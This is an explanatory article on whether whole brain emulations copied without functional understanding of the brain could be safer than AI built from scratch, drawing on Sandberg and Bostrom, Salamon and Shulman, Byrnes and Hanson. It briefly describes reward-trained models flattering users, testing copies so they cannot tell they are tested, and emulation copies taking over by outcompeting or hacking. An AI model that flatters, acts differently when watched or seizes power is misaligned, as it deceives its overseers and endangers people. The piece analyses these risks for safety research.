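# Can a brain emulation be safe if its builders do not understand how minds work?

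## What is a brain emulation, and in what sense could it be a black box?

Whole brain emulation, often called "uploading", is the proposal to copy a particular brain into software. Researchers would scan the brain in fine detail, build a computer model from the scan, and run the model so that it behaves essentially as the original brain would. Nobody has done this for any animal. Many of the scientists working towards it want a brain they can experiment on freely, or a quick way to test psychiatric treatments. Others are interested because a copy of a trustworthy person might be safer than any machine intelligence engineers could design, since it would have that person's values.

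In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagined software with human-level intelligence whose makers understood little about the brain beyond its smallest working parts. The standard technical account of brain emulation is still *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

### From tissue to program

A brain processes information mainly through neurons, cells that send electrical signals, and synapses, the junctions where one neuron influences another. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. In the usual plan for emulating a brain, technicians preserve a dead brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre) and photograph every slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result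 is a connectome, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them.

Complete connectomes exist only for small animals. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) lists about ten for the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, and a few for the fruit fly, which has roughly 140,000. The largest piece of human brain mapped in this detail is about a cubic millimetre and contains some 16,000 identified cells, of which people have fully checked 104.

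A connectome cannot run by itself, because it shows which neurons touch but not how readily each one fires or how long it takes to recover. Modellers fill this gap by representing every neuron as a formula with adjustable numbers, which they set from recordings of living brains or, where they have no recordings, from guesses based on structure. They also need plasticity rules, which describe how neurons and synapses change over minutes to days, because learning and memory depend on these changes. To run the model, a computer advances all the formulas through time together, feeds in sights and sounds from a real or virtual body, and sends the results back to that body as movement. Modellers then validate the emulation by testing whether it matches the brain it came from, for example by comparing its activity with recordings they did not use to set the numbers.

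In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons names four things that any viable emulation must include: the wiring diagram, some non-neuronal cells and hormone-like signals, accurate neural activity, and plasticity. No existing model has all four.

Tracking every atom in a brain would be impractical, so emulation depends on scale separation, which means that one can predict behaviour at one level of detail without modelling the levels below it. Computers have this property, so someone emulating an old machine can track its bits and ignore the electric currents underneath. Turbulent fluids lack it, because predicting the large swirls requires modelling the small ones too. Sandberg and Bostrom treat it as an open question whether the brain has scale separation, and they accept that emulation would be infeasible if no suitable level exists. Most participants in their 2007 workshop guessed that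 the right level lay somewhere between networks of firing neurons and the chemistry inside small compartments of each cell. They thought a scanner would have to resolve details of about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres to work at that level.

### Same outputs, same workings

The word "emulation" comes from computer science, and Sandberg and Bostrom give it a formal meaning. Take a system with an internal state x. At each step the state changes by a rule f, which depends on the current state and the input I, and the system produces an output O by a rule g:

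x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))

O(t) = g(x(t))

Another system, with its own state X and rules F and G, *simulates* the original if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It *emulates* the original if F = f as well. The states of the two systems must then correspond one to one, and the same rule must carry each state to the next, but the states can take different physical forms. For example, a voltage in a cell can become a number in memory.

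This standard is too strict for a brain emulation. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so a tiny initial difference can grow until the copy behaves differently from the original. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. An emulation of a person would then do things the person could well have done, but you couldn't use it to predict what the person will actually do on a given day.

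The distinction matters most in situations that nobody tested. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may reproduce the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent one, because the diary holds far less information than the writer's brain. An emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that there is none.

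Size doesn't turn a simulation into an emulation either. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China ran a model with as many neurons as a human brain. Schons explains that they extrapolated its wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's head. The scan was far too coarse to show single cells, so the connections were educated guesses.

The phrase "digital twin" also needs care. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists intend to collect over five years. Training pushes a model to match the data, but its inner workings may still differ from those of a brain, which would make the twin a simulation rather than an emulation.

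### How much of a person the copy has to capture

There are many stages between microscope images of a brain and a working copy of a person, and Sandberg and Bostrom sort them into levels of success.

| Level | Name | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Parts list | An inventory of the brain's parts at some size scale, with their properties and interactions |
| 1b | Complete scan | A high-resolution 3D scan of a whole brain |
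| 2 | Brain database | Scan and parts list combined, so that every part of the brain has a counterpart in the model |
| 3 | Functional brain emulation | A running model with basic brain-like activity, such as deep sleep or wakefulness |
| 4 | Species generic brain emulation | The full range of human behaviour and learning capacity, but nobody in particular |
| 5 | Individual brain emulation | Activity characteristic of one particular brain, with most of its memories and skills |
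| 6a | Social role-fit emulation | The ability to fill a human role, such as a job; at the limit, acquaintances cannot tell copy from original |
| 6b | Mind emulation | Conscious experience of the same kind as the original's |
| 6c | Personal identity emulation | The copy counts as a continuation of the original person |

The safety argument requires level 5. A level 4 emulation has a human-like mind but no track record, because it does not copy a particular person whose past conduct could be evidence of how it will behave. The argument also requires the ability to learn, which first appears at level 4. Its supporters want copies to do long and difficult work, such as research on making other AI safe, and a copy that could not form new memories would be of little use for that. The argument does not require 6b or 6c, because it concerns what the copy does, not whether the copy is conscious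 or is really the same person.

Level 5 as written may even be too lenient. It requires only that the copy's activity resemble that of the original brain more than that of any other brain. A copy could meet this standard and still be noticeably colder or more impulsive than the original person, and the safety argument depends on those traits.

Calling a model an "emulation" implies even less. Zanichelli and colleagues set minimum requirements for a "minimal brain emulation", and they stress that a model can meet these requirements without being faithful. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay arguing that such research speeds up dangerous AI, adds that the requirements do not seem to include any plasticity. Schons expects the first human emulations to be generic, which would put them at level 4, because modellers will almost certainly have to pool data from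 many brains.

### Emulations and other kinds of AI

Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, compares three routes to human-level AI. Emulation copies a particular human brain. De novo AI is designed from scratch rather than copied from a brain. This includes today's language models, although engineers write only their learning procedure and the rest comes from training on human text. Neuromorphic, or brain-like, AI lies between the two, using principles learned from brains without copying any particular person's brain. Bostrom, in The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, describes it as having elements "cribbed from biology" in a form that is not fully realistic. The borders are not sharp, and Eth places a model of a generic human brain somewhere between neuromorphic AI and emulation. The level-4 models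 that Schons expects would fall there.

Research towards emulation will also produce partial brain emulations, which are models, methods or tools that reproduce some of what makes a brain capable, but not a whole person. Sandberg and Bostrom used the term for complete working copies of small systems such as a retina. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* uses it more broadly, and would count a very accurate long-term model of a single neuron. The broad sense is more useful here because AI developers can borrow a method as easily as a model. Spillover is the use of results from emulation research to build AI that is not an emulation. Bostrom thought that emulation efforts would probably spill over into brain-like AI before they produced even a crude, distorted copy of a human.

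### Two kinds of understanding

Suppose an insurance company calculates its premiums with an old program file. The people who wrote it have left and the readable source code is lost, so only a long string of processor instructions remains. Engineers know exactly what each instruction does, such as adding two numbers or jumping to a certain line if the result is zero. So they can write software that mimics the old processor, run the file on a new machine, and get the correct premiums. They can do all this without knowing why the program charges one customer more than another. To find that out, they would have to decompile the file, which means turning it back into readable code, and then work out what each piece is for.

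The engineers have component-level understanding of the program. For a brain, that means knowing how each part, such as a neuron or synapse, responds to its inputs and changes over time. The engineers lack functional understanding, which for a brain means knowing what the parts compute together and why this yields thought, learning and motives. Hanson made a similar comparison in 1994, saying that people can move a program to a new machine without understanding it if they understand the language it was written in. Sandberg and Bostrom also hold that an emulation needs a lot of component-level understanding and relatively little functional understanding. But in one respect the comparison makes brain emulation look easier than it is, because chip makers publish what every instruction does and no equivalent manual exists for neurons.

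### Three things "black box" can mean

A black box is a system that people use and trust without knowing how its internal workings produce its behaviour. Someone who calls an emulation a black box may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

The mildest claim is that the builders have copied the parts correctly but cannot explain how the parts produce thought. The insurance engineers are in this position. Companies that build language models are in roughly the same position, so this kind of ignorance does nothing to make a system safe.

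A stronger claim is that nobody can usefully alter the emulation. Byrnes (2023), in *Examples informing my pessimism on uploading*, describes an uninterpretable "binary blob" that perfectly reproduces one smart, kind adult and can do nothing else. Random changes mostly just break it. Byrnes would welcome such a blob because people could run many fast copies of it but could not give it ten times as many cortical neurons or replace its human drives with a drive to maximise a share price. He does not believe there is a workable way to make one.

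People may be able to change a system even if they cannot explain it. Salamon discusses this in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman. She compares the brain to "spaghetti code", tangled code that no programmer would want to edit. Yet evolution modified brains without any understanding of them, and Salamon points out that experimenters could likewise try variations, keep one that works, and immediately copy it to every available machine. Owners could also reset a copy of an emulation to a saved moment or run it at a hundred times human speed without editing its internal structure.

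Another claim is that people would trust the emulation because of whom it was copied from, without inspecting it, much as patients rely on a surgeon without examining the surgeon's brain. Salamon calls emulations "a relatively known quantity" for this reason. This kind of trust requires an accurate copy, and builders who do not know how the original works may find it hard to tell whether they have one. It does not require the builders to be ignorant, since a copy of a good person would be just as good if science understood every circuit in it.

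The safety argument combines all three claims. According to the argument, people who understand neurons and synapses, but not thought, could copy a particular trustworthy person, including their motives and capacity to learn, and have good reason to believe that the copy was faithful. Their ignorance would also protect everyone else, because research that never explained how brains think would give AI developers little they could use. This combination may be impossible, because anyone able to build and check such a copy might first have learned enough to build less safe AI. Even if it is possible, it would still have to make a difference in a world where AI designed from scratch is already far ahead.

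## Why might an emulation be safer than an AI designed from scratch?

The argument for building emulations first has four premises:

1. Researchers can make a faithful copy of a particular person, including that person's values and ability to learn.
2. The person they copy is trustworthy.
3. The copy stays trustworthy in its new situation, in which it may run far faster than a human, have thousands of duplicates, and depend on hardware that somebody else owns.
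4. The researchers can finish before anyone builds more dangerous AI, or can at least finish without helping anyone build it.

If all four are true, the world would have digital workers with human values before it had to deal with machines whose goals nobody could be sure of. Those workers could help make later AI safe.

Someone who gives each of the four premises an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it hold, should give all four together only about 41% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). This might still be enough, because emulation only has to be safer than AI designed from scratch, which most supporters of the argument thought was very unlikely to be safe. But some failures would do more harm than others. Researchers who copy the wrong person may be able to switch the copy off, but if their work helps other people build dangerous AI, they have done harm even if they never finish an emulation.

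### Copying values instead of specifying them

Engineers who design an AI from scratch have to give it goals, either by writing a formula for it to maximise or by rewarding behaviour that people like. Marblestone and Payne, in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, describe how companies use rewards to train language models. Many people give answers a thumbs up or down, and training pushes the model towards what they approved of. With either method, somebody has to turn what people care about into a signal, and the signal may not match what they care about. For example, a model that learns to win approval may flatter its users when it should correct them.

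Salamon compared designing a powerful AI that would leave human life intact to threading a needle. Values differ starkly even between animal species, she said, and the range of possible values seems much wider still.

Researchers who copied a brain could preserve a person's values without knowing how to specify them. Engineers can likewise move an old insurance program to a new machine and keep the company's pricing policy, even if none of them could write that policy down. Nobody can identify the synapses that make a particular woman honest, but a copy that included every relevant part of her brain would include whatever makes her honest. The researchers would still have to find an honest person, which is hard, though people have long practice at it.

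Supporters of the argument also see an advantage in getting competence and values from the same source. A company racing to build AI from scratch can make a capable system first and work on its goals later. A team making an emulation would find it harder to put off work on goals, because a copy good enough to work at all would probably have roughly the motives of the original.

An emulation could plausibly inherit the original person's values if copying errors are spread evenly over the brain, but they may not be. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* ("x-risk" means existential risk), Byrnes (2023) thinks that large learning systems such as the cortex produce most of human intelligence, while deeper circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem produce the innate drives behind compassion and morality. If scientists worked out the cortex first and built emulations before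 understanding the deeper circuits, he expects that the copies might be as clever as the originals but lack the drives that made the originals safe.

### Salamon and Shulman's case

Salamon gave her talk on 4 August 2011 at AGI-11, a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full breadth of human abilities. The conference's *Schedule* (2011) lists the talk in a workshop on the ethics of advanced AGI. She and Shulman worked at the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI (2014) released the video and transcript.

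Salamon's talk abstract, *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, mentions an informal poll at a workshop connected with the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of machine intelligence. The "vast majority" of participants believed that emulation would allow a safer route to AGI. The abstract gives no numbers, and workshop attendees are not a random sample. One participant later recalled that the only people who did not hope for emulation first were building AGI themselves. Another account from the time attributed the hope mainly to fear of a sudden jump in AI capability, rather than to optimism about emulation. The poll is therefore better evidence of how dangerous these people thought AI was than of how safe an emulation would be.

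One reason is that people already know a good deal about what tempts other people, how isolation affects them, and which arrangements keep them honest. Researchers could use this knowledge to choose whom to copy and to set up institutions for the copies long before the first scan. Salamon and Shulman's abstract also mentions mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which people who follow their own interests still produce the result the designer wants. Nobody can design such rules for an AI without knowing its goals. Preparing early also matters because developers in an arms race are tempted to skip safety work that would delay them.

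Researchers could also test a copy in ways that nobody can test a person. To find out whether a candidate would take a bribe, they could load a saved copy, make an offer, record the answer, then reload the same saved state and make a larger offer to a copy that remembers nothing of the first. If the copy refuses in 1,000 independent trials, they can be 95% confident that it would accept in fewer than about 0.3% of such cases. The trials have to differ a little, because a program restarted from the same state with the same inputs may repeat itself. The result also covers only the temptations that the testers thought of, and only if the copy cannot tell that it is being tested.

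Salamon suggested putting copies that had passed such tests into narrow, carefully designed roles, so that the whole system would be more predictable than any individual in it. She illustrated this with the Panopticon, a prison design in which inmates never know when a guard is watching. She called the picture dystopian and accepted that moral objections might prevent anyone from treating emulations this way.

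Her remaining reasons depend on an emulation being software. People cannot supervise an AI that thinks much faster than they do, but a large staff of fast emulations might be able to. Copies of one person might also cooperate more easily than strangers do. But Shulman (2010) had already argued, in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, that competition would favour groups of related copies whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. Such groups could help solve global coordination problems, but they could also override human values.

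### Turning four years into four thousand

Salamon's most striking example concerns time. Imagine an arms race in which one side is ahead, as the United States was when it built the atomic bomb four years before any other country. If the leader gets to emulation first and has enough hardware to run the copies at many times human speed, the copies experience more time than the calendar shows:

subjective years = calendar years of lead × speed-up

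With a four-year lead and a speed-up of 1,000, the copies would have 4,000 subjective years to design safety measures before the rival caught up. At a speed-up of 100, which Salamon also mentioned, they would have 400.

These figures are upper limits because they assume the copies start work on the first day of the lead. If the team spends three of its four years scanning, debugging and checking, the copies have only 1,000 subjective years left, even at 1,000 times human speed. That speed-up is also an assumption about future hardware.

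The copies would also gain little besides thinking time. Running a researcher faster does not speed up the outside world, so an experiment that keeps a computer busy for a month would take about 83 subjective years for a researcher running at 1,000 times human speed. Over 4,000 subjective years, the emulated researchers could run only as many computer experiments as fit into four calendar years.

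Salamon counted it in emulation's favour that emulated researchers would have so much time to think for each unit of computing power. According to her abstract, this would push them towards deep theory and away from brute force. In the talk she borrowed a joke from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, the "Moore's Law of Mad Science", by which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. The idea behind the joke is that as computers get more powerful, people need less insight to build something dangerous with them. Emulations would speed up along with the computers they ran on, so from their point of view the computers would never get faster and the drop would stop.

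The value of the 4,000 years depends on what kind of work AI safety requires. If it resembles mathematics, where a few people with a lot of time can make a lot of progress, the advantage would be enormous. If researchers have to train large systems and see what goes wrong, they would spend most of the 4,000 years waiting for results.

### Emulation as a stopping place on the way to something else

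Salamon sorted possible futures into those that last and those that lead on to something else. The lasting kind includes human extinction, totalitarianism, and both controlled and uncontrolled versions of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly designs better AI. She put a world with emulations in the second group, along with today's world, and did not claim that it would be safe to stay in.

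She gave three reasons. If human researchers can design AGI, emulated researchers can do it faster, and they could also use the 4,000 subjective years for that work. Copies of a single person could multiply across the available hardware and take over, either by outcompeting everyone else or by hacking. Even if no one took over, competition could gradually erode human values, because employers might prefer minds with the job skills and without the rest of the personality.

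Salamon therefore asked whether a period with emulations would make a good final outcome more likely, and thought it probably would. She was least sure whether anyone could make emulation arrive first, since the same research speeds up brain-like AI, and she concluded only that the plan was worth investigating. People were still investigating it more than a decade later. In May 2024, the Foresight Institute brought 60 experts to Berkeley for a two-day workshop on how emulation and other neurotechnology might help to align AGI (make its goals match human ones).

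### Why ignorance might be a safeguard

Salamon and Shulman's argument does not require the builders to be ignorant of how the brain works, but Byrnes gives a reason to hope they are ignorant. He compares two forms an emulation's source code might take.

The code of an emulation built without understanding how minds work is an immense list of parts. A typical entry gives the properties of neuron 782,384,364 and records that a certain type of synapse connects it to neuron 935,783,951. A reader can't tell from the list which entries have to do with greed or arithmetic. Byrnes calls this unreadable file a "binary blob".

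In the other, the code resembles an unusually complicated machine-learning program. Its parts have sensible names, such as "value function" and "prediction error vector", because the builders worked out what each part is for. The program also loads giant tables of numbers from a scan of one person's brain. The tables hold the person's memories, beliefs and desires, and are as unreadable as the list of neurons.

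Both programs might behave identically when run, and either could supply large numbers of fast, trustworthy researchers. But the readable program keeps the learning machinery separate from the tables that encode the person. Someone who understood the parts well enough to name them could discard the tables, enlarge the machinery, attach different drives and train a new mind that was not a copy of any person. That mind would have the power of a human brain, perhaps much more, but it would not have inherited its character from a trustworthy original.

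A responsible team could decline to do this, but Byrnes doubts that the decision would stay with one team. He allows that a secret project with good internal controls might keep to that decision, but secrets are hard to keep for long, and once anyone published the results, other people would try all sorts of experiments. He guesses that emulations would exist for a couple of years at most before brain-like AI arrived. By Salamon's arithmetic, two years at 1,000 times human speed is still 2,000 subjective years, so a readable emulation could also be valuable if its owners acted quickly and used it for safety work.

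Ignorance may protect less than Byrnes's thought experiment suggests. Anyone who had the unreadable file could pause it, look up any number in it, change a single synapse and run it again, which neuroscientists cannot do with a living brain. The file would be the best tool yet for learning how the brain works, so it might not stay unreadable for long.

An owner could also change the person without editing the file. A copy that can do research has to be able to learn, and a mind that learns can be worn down or indoctrinated, as human minds can. An owner with bad intentions might not even need to change the person, since a kind person who has been thoroughly deceived can do a lot of damage.

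Some researchers instead hope that understanding the brain will make AI safer. Marblestone and Payne want maps of the deep-brain structures involved in reward, self-control and sociality, because these could give engineers clues about how to design goals for AI. Their plan works only if people come to understand those structures. Byrnes also favours this kind of mapping, although he likes the idea of an emulation file that nobody can read.

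### A person as a specification of human behaviour

An emulation might be useful to alignment researchers even if it were never put to work. Researchers who want an AI to learn what people value can study only samples of human behaviour, such as what people have written or the choices they have faced and made. With a faithful emulation, they could also learn how a person would behave in any other situation.

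In decision theory, a person's *policy*, π(a | h), is the probability that the person takes action a after a history of experiences h. Ordinary data contain a limited number of histories, each with the action that followed. But researchers could give an emulation any history, run the emulation many times from that history, and count how often each action followed. They would then have the whole policy in a form that a computer could use.

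Some alignment researchers hope to infer the person's goals from the emulation's policy. One idea is to look for a goal that the person pursues more effectively than almost any randomly chosen program would, favoring goals that are short to state. Engineers could then build an AI to pursue that goal. The method might work even if the emulation were far too slow to be a useful researcher. It also relies much less on the copy staying trustworthy in its new situation, because nobody would have to give the copy any power.

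Using a copy of a person to specify their values still requires the copy to be faithful. It is also morally troubling if the copy is conscious, since the only way to find out what someone would do in a terrible situation is to put the copy through it. People often act against their own values out of weakness or misunderstanding, and a complete specification of what a person does would include those lapses. To infer the person's values from this behaviour, researchers would have to write their own rule for telling mistakes from preferences, which is part of the problem that copying was supposed to avoid.

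## Can a brain be copied part by part without knowing how it thinks?

Some people argue that understanding a brain's components is almost enough to copy it. Sandberg and Bostrom make this case under the heading "Little need for whole-system understanding". In their view, the builders mainly need a database of all the relevant low-level facts about one brain and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment.

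Suppose the brain ties the features of an object into one concept by making groups of neurons fire in rhythm. A modeller doesn't need to know this theory. The rhythm comes from the properties of the neurons and their connections, so a model that gets those right will produce the rhythm anyway.

### What has to be true for this to work

Besides scale separation, Sandberg and Bostrom list several assumptions behind the plan:

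- *Computability*: a computer can calculate everything in the brain's activity that affects behaviour.
- *Non-organicism*: builders have to understand the parts and how they interact, but not the brain as a whole.
- *Component tractability*: scientists can understand the parts, at the chosen level of detail, well enough to simulate them accurately.
- *Simulation tractability*: a computer that people could actually build can run the model.
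- *Brain-centredness*: the model needs the brain and some parts of the body, but not the whole body.

Non-organicism is the black-box claim that a brain can be copied without understanding how it works as a whole. Most of the biological difficulties concern component tractability, the assumption that the brain's parts can be understood well enough to simulate, because a builder who doesn't understand the whole has only the parts to rely on.

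Sandberg and Bostrom write that nobody can achieve brain emulation without "some functional understanding". Builders need theories to work out which data matter, and they need to know something about higher-level brain activity to test their models. Sandberg and Bostrom expect them to gain a broad grasp of many low-level processes, but far less than a full explanation of thought. So the dispute is about how much functional understanding an emulation requires, and whether that amount would already be enough to build other kinds of AI.

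The amount depends on how finely the model divides the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom describe eleven kinds of model, from programs that represent whole mental functions down to quantum physics. These four matter most here:

| Kind of model | What it keeps track of |
|---|---|
| Spiking network | When each neuron fires, and the changing state of its synapses |
| Electrophysiology | The above, plus ion channels, voltages, currents and the effects of chemicals that alter how a neuron behaves |
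| Metabolome | The above, plus concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules in each compartment of the cell |
| Proteome | The above, plus concentrations of proteins and the activity of genes |

A coarse model needs little computing power, but its builders must understand the brain well enough to describe what a whole region does in a few equations. A fine model needs enormous amounts of data and computing power, but the rules for its parts are closer to ordinary chemistry and physics. Builders can therefore make up for a lack of understanding with detail, as long as they can collect the data and have enough computing power to run the model. Most participants in the 2007 workshop favoured a range that covers the first three kinds of model in the table, but two participants thought an emulation might need elements even finer than the proteome, at least at first.

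### Why the relevant variables might be few

A brain contains far more physical detail than anyone could record, so copying it part by part works only if most of that detail doesn't matter. Hanson, an economist, gives a reason to expect this in his book *The Age of Em* (2016), which Byrnes quotes at length. The brain's main job is to turn incoming signals into changes of state and outgoing signals, and evolution has selected brains that do this reliably. If every stray physical event in a cell disturbed its signals, the brain would be unreliable. Hanson therefore expects the few variables that carry signals to be fairly well isolated from the many that don't. The brain's signal processing is the sum of what its cells do, so once scientists can model how each cell handles signals, they can model the whole brain with proportionally more resources.

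Hanson had defended this idea in a blog exchange with the technology writer Timothy Lee in January 2011. Lee pointed out that people can emulate a computer because engineers designed it to a specification that sets out which details matter. Brain modellers, he argued, would have to guess what to leave out, and their small errors would grow as they do in a weather forecast. Hanson answered in *Signal Mappers Decouple* that weather is a poor comparison because nothing ever selected the weather for processing signals. As evidence, he noted that about 200,000 people already had artificial ears, which work without simulating all the physics of a real ear. He also argued that the brain must be insensitive to much of what goes on inside it, because people can still do most jobs after a knock on the head or a moderate dose of a drug that interferes with neurotransmitters.

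In *Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation* (2011), Lee objected that Hanson had earlier suggested engineers could simply scan neurons and move them to a computer, but now wanted them to identify the brain's key signals. To Lee, this sounded a lot like understanding how the brain works. Hanson replied that engineers need only a decent model of each cell type. He later told Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that they would not have to know why those cells produce a mind at higher levels of organisation.

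Hanson's evidence is weaker for a trustworthy copy than for a useful one. An artificial ear splits sound into frequency bands and stimulates the matching parts of the hearing nerve. Its designers could build it because scientists had already worked out that the inner ear does this, so its success depended on understanding the ear's function. Hanson also thought the equivalent of "human brains on mild drugs" would be good enough, because he wanted emulations that could replace workers. An accountant can still add up figures after two glasses of wine, but wine loosens self-restraint, and the safety argument relies on the copy having as much self-restraint as the original.

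There is also evidence that selection doesn't always keep signals separate from everything else. In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, Byrnes describes a 1996 experiment in which the engineer Adrian Thompson used a computer to evolve a circuit on a reconfigurable chip. The circuit used only 37 logic gates for a task that seemed to need more. It did not use all its transistors as on/off switches, and it seemed to exploit electromagnetic or power-line effects that a normal wiring diagram leaves out. It also behaved differently on other chips of the same model. Byrnes suspects that neurons have dozens of such side channels and that evolution sometimes uses them.

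Hanson could reply that Thompson's circuit only had to work on one chip. A brain has to work through fevers, growth and minor injuries, so selection should disfavour designs that depend on delicate side effects. That is a good reason to expect some isolation. But a modeller still wouldn't know which variables are isolated, and robust side channels would survive selection.

### Copying a chip without explaining it

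The MOS 6502, a complex information processor, has been copied part by part, from microscope images to a working simulation. The chip was used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64, and a nearly identical version was used in the Atari game console. A group called Visual6502 dissolved the chip's casing, photographed the silicon through a light microscope, and traced the wiring using software and human labelling. The group produced a map of all 3,510 transistors and a simulator that calculates each transistor's state and the voltage on every wire.

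In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) used this copy to test the methods of neuroscience. They had it start up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated each game as if it were an animal's behaviour. The experiments cover only the start-up because the simulator was too slow to play the games for long and nobody had reconstructed the joystick hardware.

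They then analysed the chip as if it were a brain. To imitate studies of brain damage, they removed one transistor at a time. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games, and a smaller group mattered for only one or two games. Transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, so it would be a mistake to conclude that a transistor needed only for Donkey Kong was specialised for that game. Some transistors seemed "tuned" to the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, as some neurons in the visual system seem tuned to features of an image, although they had no direct role in setting it. Average activity in different regions of the chip showed rhythms like those in brain recordings, but these were by-products of the computation.

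Some analyses did find real features of the chip. One, which compresses the activity of all the transistors into a few patterns, picked out the clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. But Jonas and Kording did not come close to the explanation that an electrical engineering student learns, in which the processor fetches an instruction, decodes it, and sends numbers to a unit that adds them.

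So a copy can work even when the usual methods of analysis can't explain it. That supports Sandberg and Bostrom, and suggests that an emulation that nobody can yet interpret might stay that way longer than one would expect, given that every part of it can be inspected. It is hard to tell from this study how much longer, because Jonas and Kording used textbook methods on three start-up sequences, and they note that running simpler programs on the chip might have let them separate its functions.

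The copying worked because people already understood the chip's parts. Every transistor on the chip is of the same physical type, has three terminals, and always gives the same output for the same input. A human brain has hundreds of types of neuron and a similar variety of proteins at each synapse, and its neurons behave partly at random. The chip was also designed to have scale separation. Visual6502 could therefore go straight from a wiring diagram to a working model, which nobody can do with a connectome.

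### What ignorance costs in computing power

The copied chip was slow because simulating a machine's smallest parts takes far more computation than the machine's task requires. Byrnes illustrates this in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) with two ways to multiply two numbers on a laptop. The laptop can multiply them directly, or it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them. Both give the right answer, but the simulation takes orders of magnitude longer.

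Emulating a machine more faithfully can take much more computing power, as old video games show. The Super Nintendo console of 1990 ran at about 3 megahertz. In the 1990s, hobbyists wrote emulators that ran its games well enough on 25-megahertz computers, with special patches for games that went wrong. A programmer who later wanted a perfectly faithful emulator struggled to get it to full speed on a 3-gigahertz machine, whose clock was a thousand times as fast as the console's. Another program simulates early games down to the individual transistor, and in 2011 even the fastest computer available could not use it to run Pong, a game from 1972, in real time.

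Byrnes guesses that people who understood the brain's learning methods could write them directly for a computer and use about a hundredth of the computing power needed to simulate the neurons. He doesn't show how he arrived at that figure. If it is roughly right, hardware that could run an emulation written this way at 1,000 times human speed would run a simulation of the neurons at only 10 times. A four-year lead would then give the copies at most 40 subjective years to work on safety instead of 4,000. Forty years of work by a large staff might still be worth having, but most of the advantage Salamon described would be gone.

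Programmers could patch the 1990s emulators when a game went wrong because they knew what the game should look like. Builders who don't know which details of a brain matter have no such guide to what they can safely leave out, so they will tend to simulate more than they need. Sandberg and Bostrom also expect this, and say early emulations may have to be more detailed than later ones.

### Chemistry that wiring diagrams miss

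Byrnes collects cases in which modellers building an emulation they can't interpret would get the wrong behaviour if they specified its parts in the obvious way.

While young are suckling, certain neurons in the hypothalamus fire together in a burst every few minutes and release a pulse of the hormone oxytocin into the blood, which makes the milk flow. Physiologists knew about the bursts but not how the neurons kept in time, since no synapses or electrical junctions linked them. Finding an explanation took about twenty years. A computer model published in 2008 reproduced the bursts by having the neurons release oxytocin and another signalling chemical from their dendrites, the branches that usually receive signals. The chemicals then spread to neighbouring cells through the surrounding fluid, so a connectome shows no connection between them. Someone who only wanted to imitate the function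 could have programmed a pulse every few minutes during suckling without this explanation.

Other effects are slow. An animal that feels sick a few hours after eating something new will avoid that food in future, but not if the sickness comes within minutes or after several days. Adaikkan and Rosenblum reported in 2015 that a new taste starts two chemical processes in neurons of the insular cortex. Both begin 15 to 30 minutes after the taste, and one wears off after about three hours and the other after about eight. A laboratory that sent signals into these neurons and recorded only the next few seconds would find that the same input sometimes gave different results, for no visible reason.

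Receptors add to the problem. Some open a channel as soon as a neurotransmitter arrives and let charged particles into the cell, which is easy to model. Others, called metabotropic receptors, start a chain of chemical reactions inside the cell. Depending on the cell, the chain may change which genes are active, how much of a signalling chemical the cell makes, or even the plasticity rules that govern how its synapses change. To model these neurons from the bottom up, scientists would presumably have to work out the chain by experiment for each type.

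Neurons may also store information through lasting changes in gene activity. Byrnes thinks that human learning happens mainly in and around synapses, and that researchers who place most of it in the nucleus are badly mistaken. But he doubts that an emulation could ignore the nucleus entirely. Gene activity appears only in the last row of the table above, below the levels that most workshop participants thought sufficient. It is also unclear whether anyone could measure it throughout the slices of a dead human brain.

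Someone who believes in copying without understanding can accept all of this and add to the parts list. Hormone release by dendrites and the hours-long action of receptors are still facts about components, and the oxytocin researchers eventually built a working model from such facts. But it is hard to know when the list is complete. Those researchers knew that their early models lacked something because the models didn't produce bursts. Modellers who don't know what behaviour to look for have no such sign that a mechanism is missing. Even when they can see that a model doesn't match the data, Byrnes says, they can't tell how serious the error is unless they know what the part is supposed to do.

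Taste aversion shows how knowing what a brain process does would help a builder. An emulated scientist doesn't need to learn to dislike foods, so a builder who knew that the slow chemistry behind taste aversion did nothing else could leave it out. But Byrnes suspects that similar processes make it easier to return to an idea from three hours ago than to one from yesterday, and a scientist without that ability might do much worse research. A builder who can't tell which processes matter has to include them all.

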